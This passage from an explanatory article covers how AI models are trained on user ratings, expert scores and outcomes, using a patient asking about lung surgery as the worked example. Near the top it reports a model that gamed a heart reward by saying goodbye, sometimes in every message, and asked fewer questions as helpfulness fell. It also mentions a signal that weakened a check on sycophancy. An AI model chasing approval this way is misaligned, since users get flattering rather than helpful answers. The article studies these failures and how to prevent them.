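| 0 | 100 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The highest weight brought 28% more hearts, but helpfulness fell by 16%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in every message. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

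A developer could predict approval almost perfectly and still know very little about reliability. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the scores from the reward model for hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts, but Han and colleagues found the model poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

None of these experiments combined users' opinions, expert judgment and real-life outcomes. The math experiment had no users. Han and colleagues checked whether people who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the assistant, but not whether its answers had helped them.

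### Sums, vetoes and a division of labor

Even accurate signals can conflict, and when they do, a developer needs a rule for choosing an answer. Suppose the patient with air under the skin asks in the evening whether lung reduction surgery would help. The table gives three possible answers with invented scores out of 10.

| Answer | User rating | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful: surgery might help | 9 | 2 |
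| Direct: surgery won't help, the likely cause is a collapsed lung, and a tube can drain the air, so go to the hospital tonight | 4 | 9 |
| Gentle: the same facts in kinder words, with the risk of waiting until morning and a question about what the patient wants to do | 6 | 8 |

The experts gave the gentle answer one point less because it did not insist on going to the hospital that night.

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. The hopeful answer wins if ratings get more than two-thirds of the weight, the direct answer wins if experts do, and the gentle one wins in between. Sums are simple and use all the information, but an answer's charm can make up for a false claim. The weights are also hard to set, as OpenAI found when a new signal from users' clicks weakened the one that had been restraining sycophancy.

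A *veto* rejects any answer that fails a test, however well it does otherwise. If answers need an expert score of at least 7, the hopeful one is rejected, and users prefer the gentle one of the remaining two. For their farewell problem, Han and colleagues similarly suggest pursuing hearts only among answers that score well on helpfulness.

Vetoes can reject good answers and let false ones through. Five independent tests that each wrongly reject 5% of good answers would together reject 23% of them. If a test misses one false answer in ten and the model writes 16 false but hopeful answers, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the misses are independent. Users would then rate that answer above the gentle one. So a veto needs the same fresh checks as any other training signal.

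The threshold matters too. If the developer raises it from 7 to 9, only the direct answer passes. The gentle answer gives the same facts but fails because it leaves the decision about the hospital to the patient.

A *division of labor* avoids this by splitting the answer into separate questions. Experts and outcomes settle the facts, including whether surgery helps, what usually causes the trapped air and how often patients who wait get worse. The patient's reflection settles whether that risk is worth taking to avoid a night in the hospital. Ratings settle matters of taste, such as how long or warm the answer should be, but only among answers with the right facts.

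Under this rule, the assistant would give the gentle answer and then adapt its advice to the patient's reply. Experts can still veto a false claim, whatever its rating, but they can no longer use the veto to impose their own attitude to risk. The rule also limits the harm from an inversion, since ratings don't determine which claims count as true.

### Where facts and values blur

The hard part is telling factual questions from questions about values. Suppose doctors estimate a 1 in 50 chance that a patient will become dangerously ill before morning. That estimate is factual, and researchers could check it against records of similar patients. The statement "You can safely wait" also assumes that a 1 in 50 chance is acceptable, though it sounds just as factual. An expert who marks it true or false is therefore also deciding for the patient whether that risk is acceptable.

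Even the facts depend on what someone chooses to measure. One doctor might count only deaths, while another also counts pain or a longer hospital stay afterward. Both could report accurate figures yet give the patient different impressions of the risk. An assistant can mention several outcomes but not all of them, so somebody has to decide which ones most patients would want to know about.

Reflection also takes time that a patient may not have. If the risk were 1 in 2, or the patient were struggling to breathe, the assistant should tell them to get emergency help immediately rather than discuss their values. The developer has to choose in advance the level of risk at which the assistant stops asking questions and insists on emergency help. Experts can say what would happen to patients at each level, and informed members of the public could help choose the level.

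Tone is partly a matter of taste, but it can also affect what a patient believes. A soothing answer that states a risk of 1 in 50 may leave the patient thinking it is 1 in 1,000. Before using ratings to choose between two wordings, a developer could show each to a different group of people and ask them what they think the risk is. If one group's estimates are much further from 1 in 50, the wording affects how accurately people understand the risk, and the developer should not use ratings to choose it.
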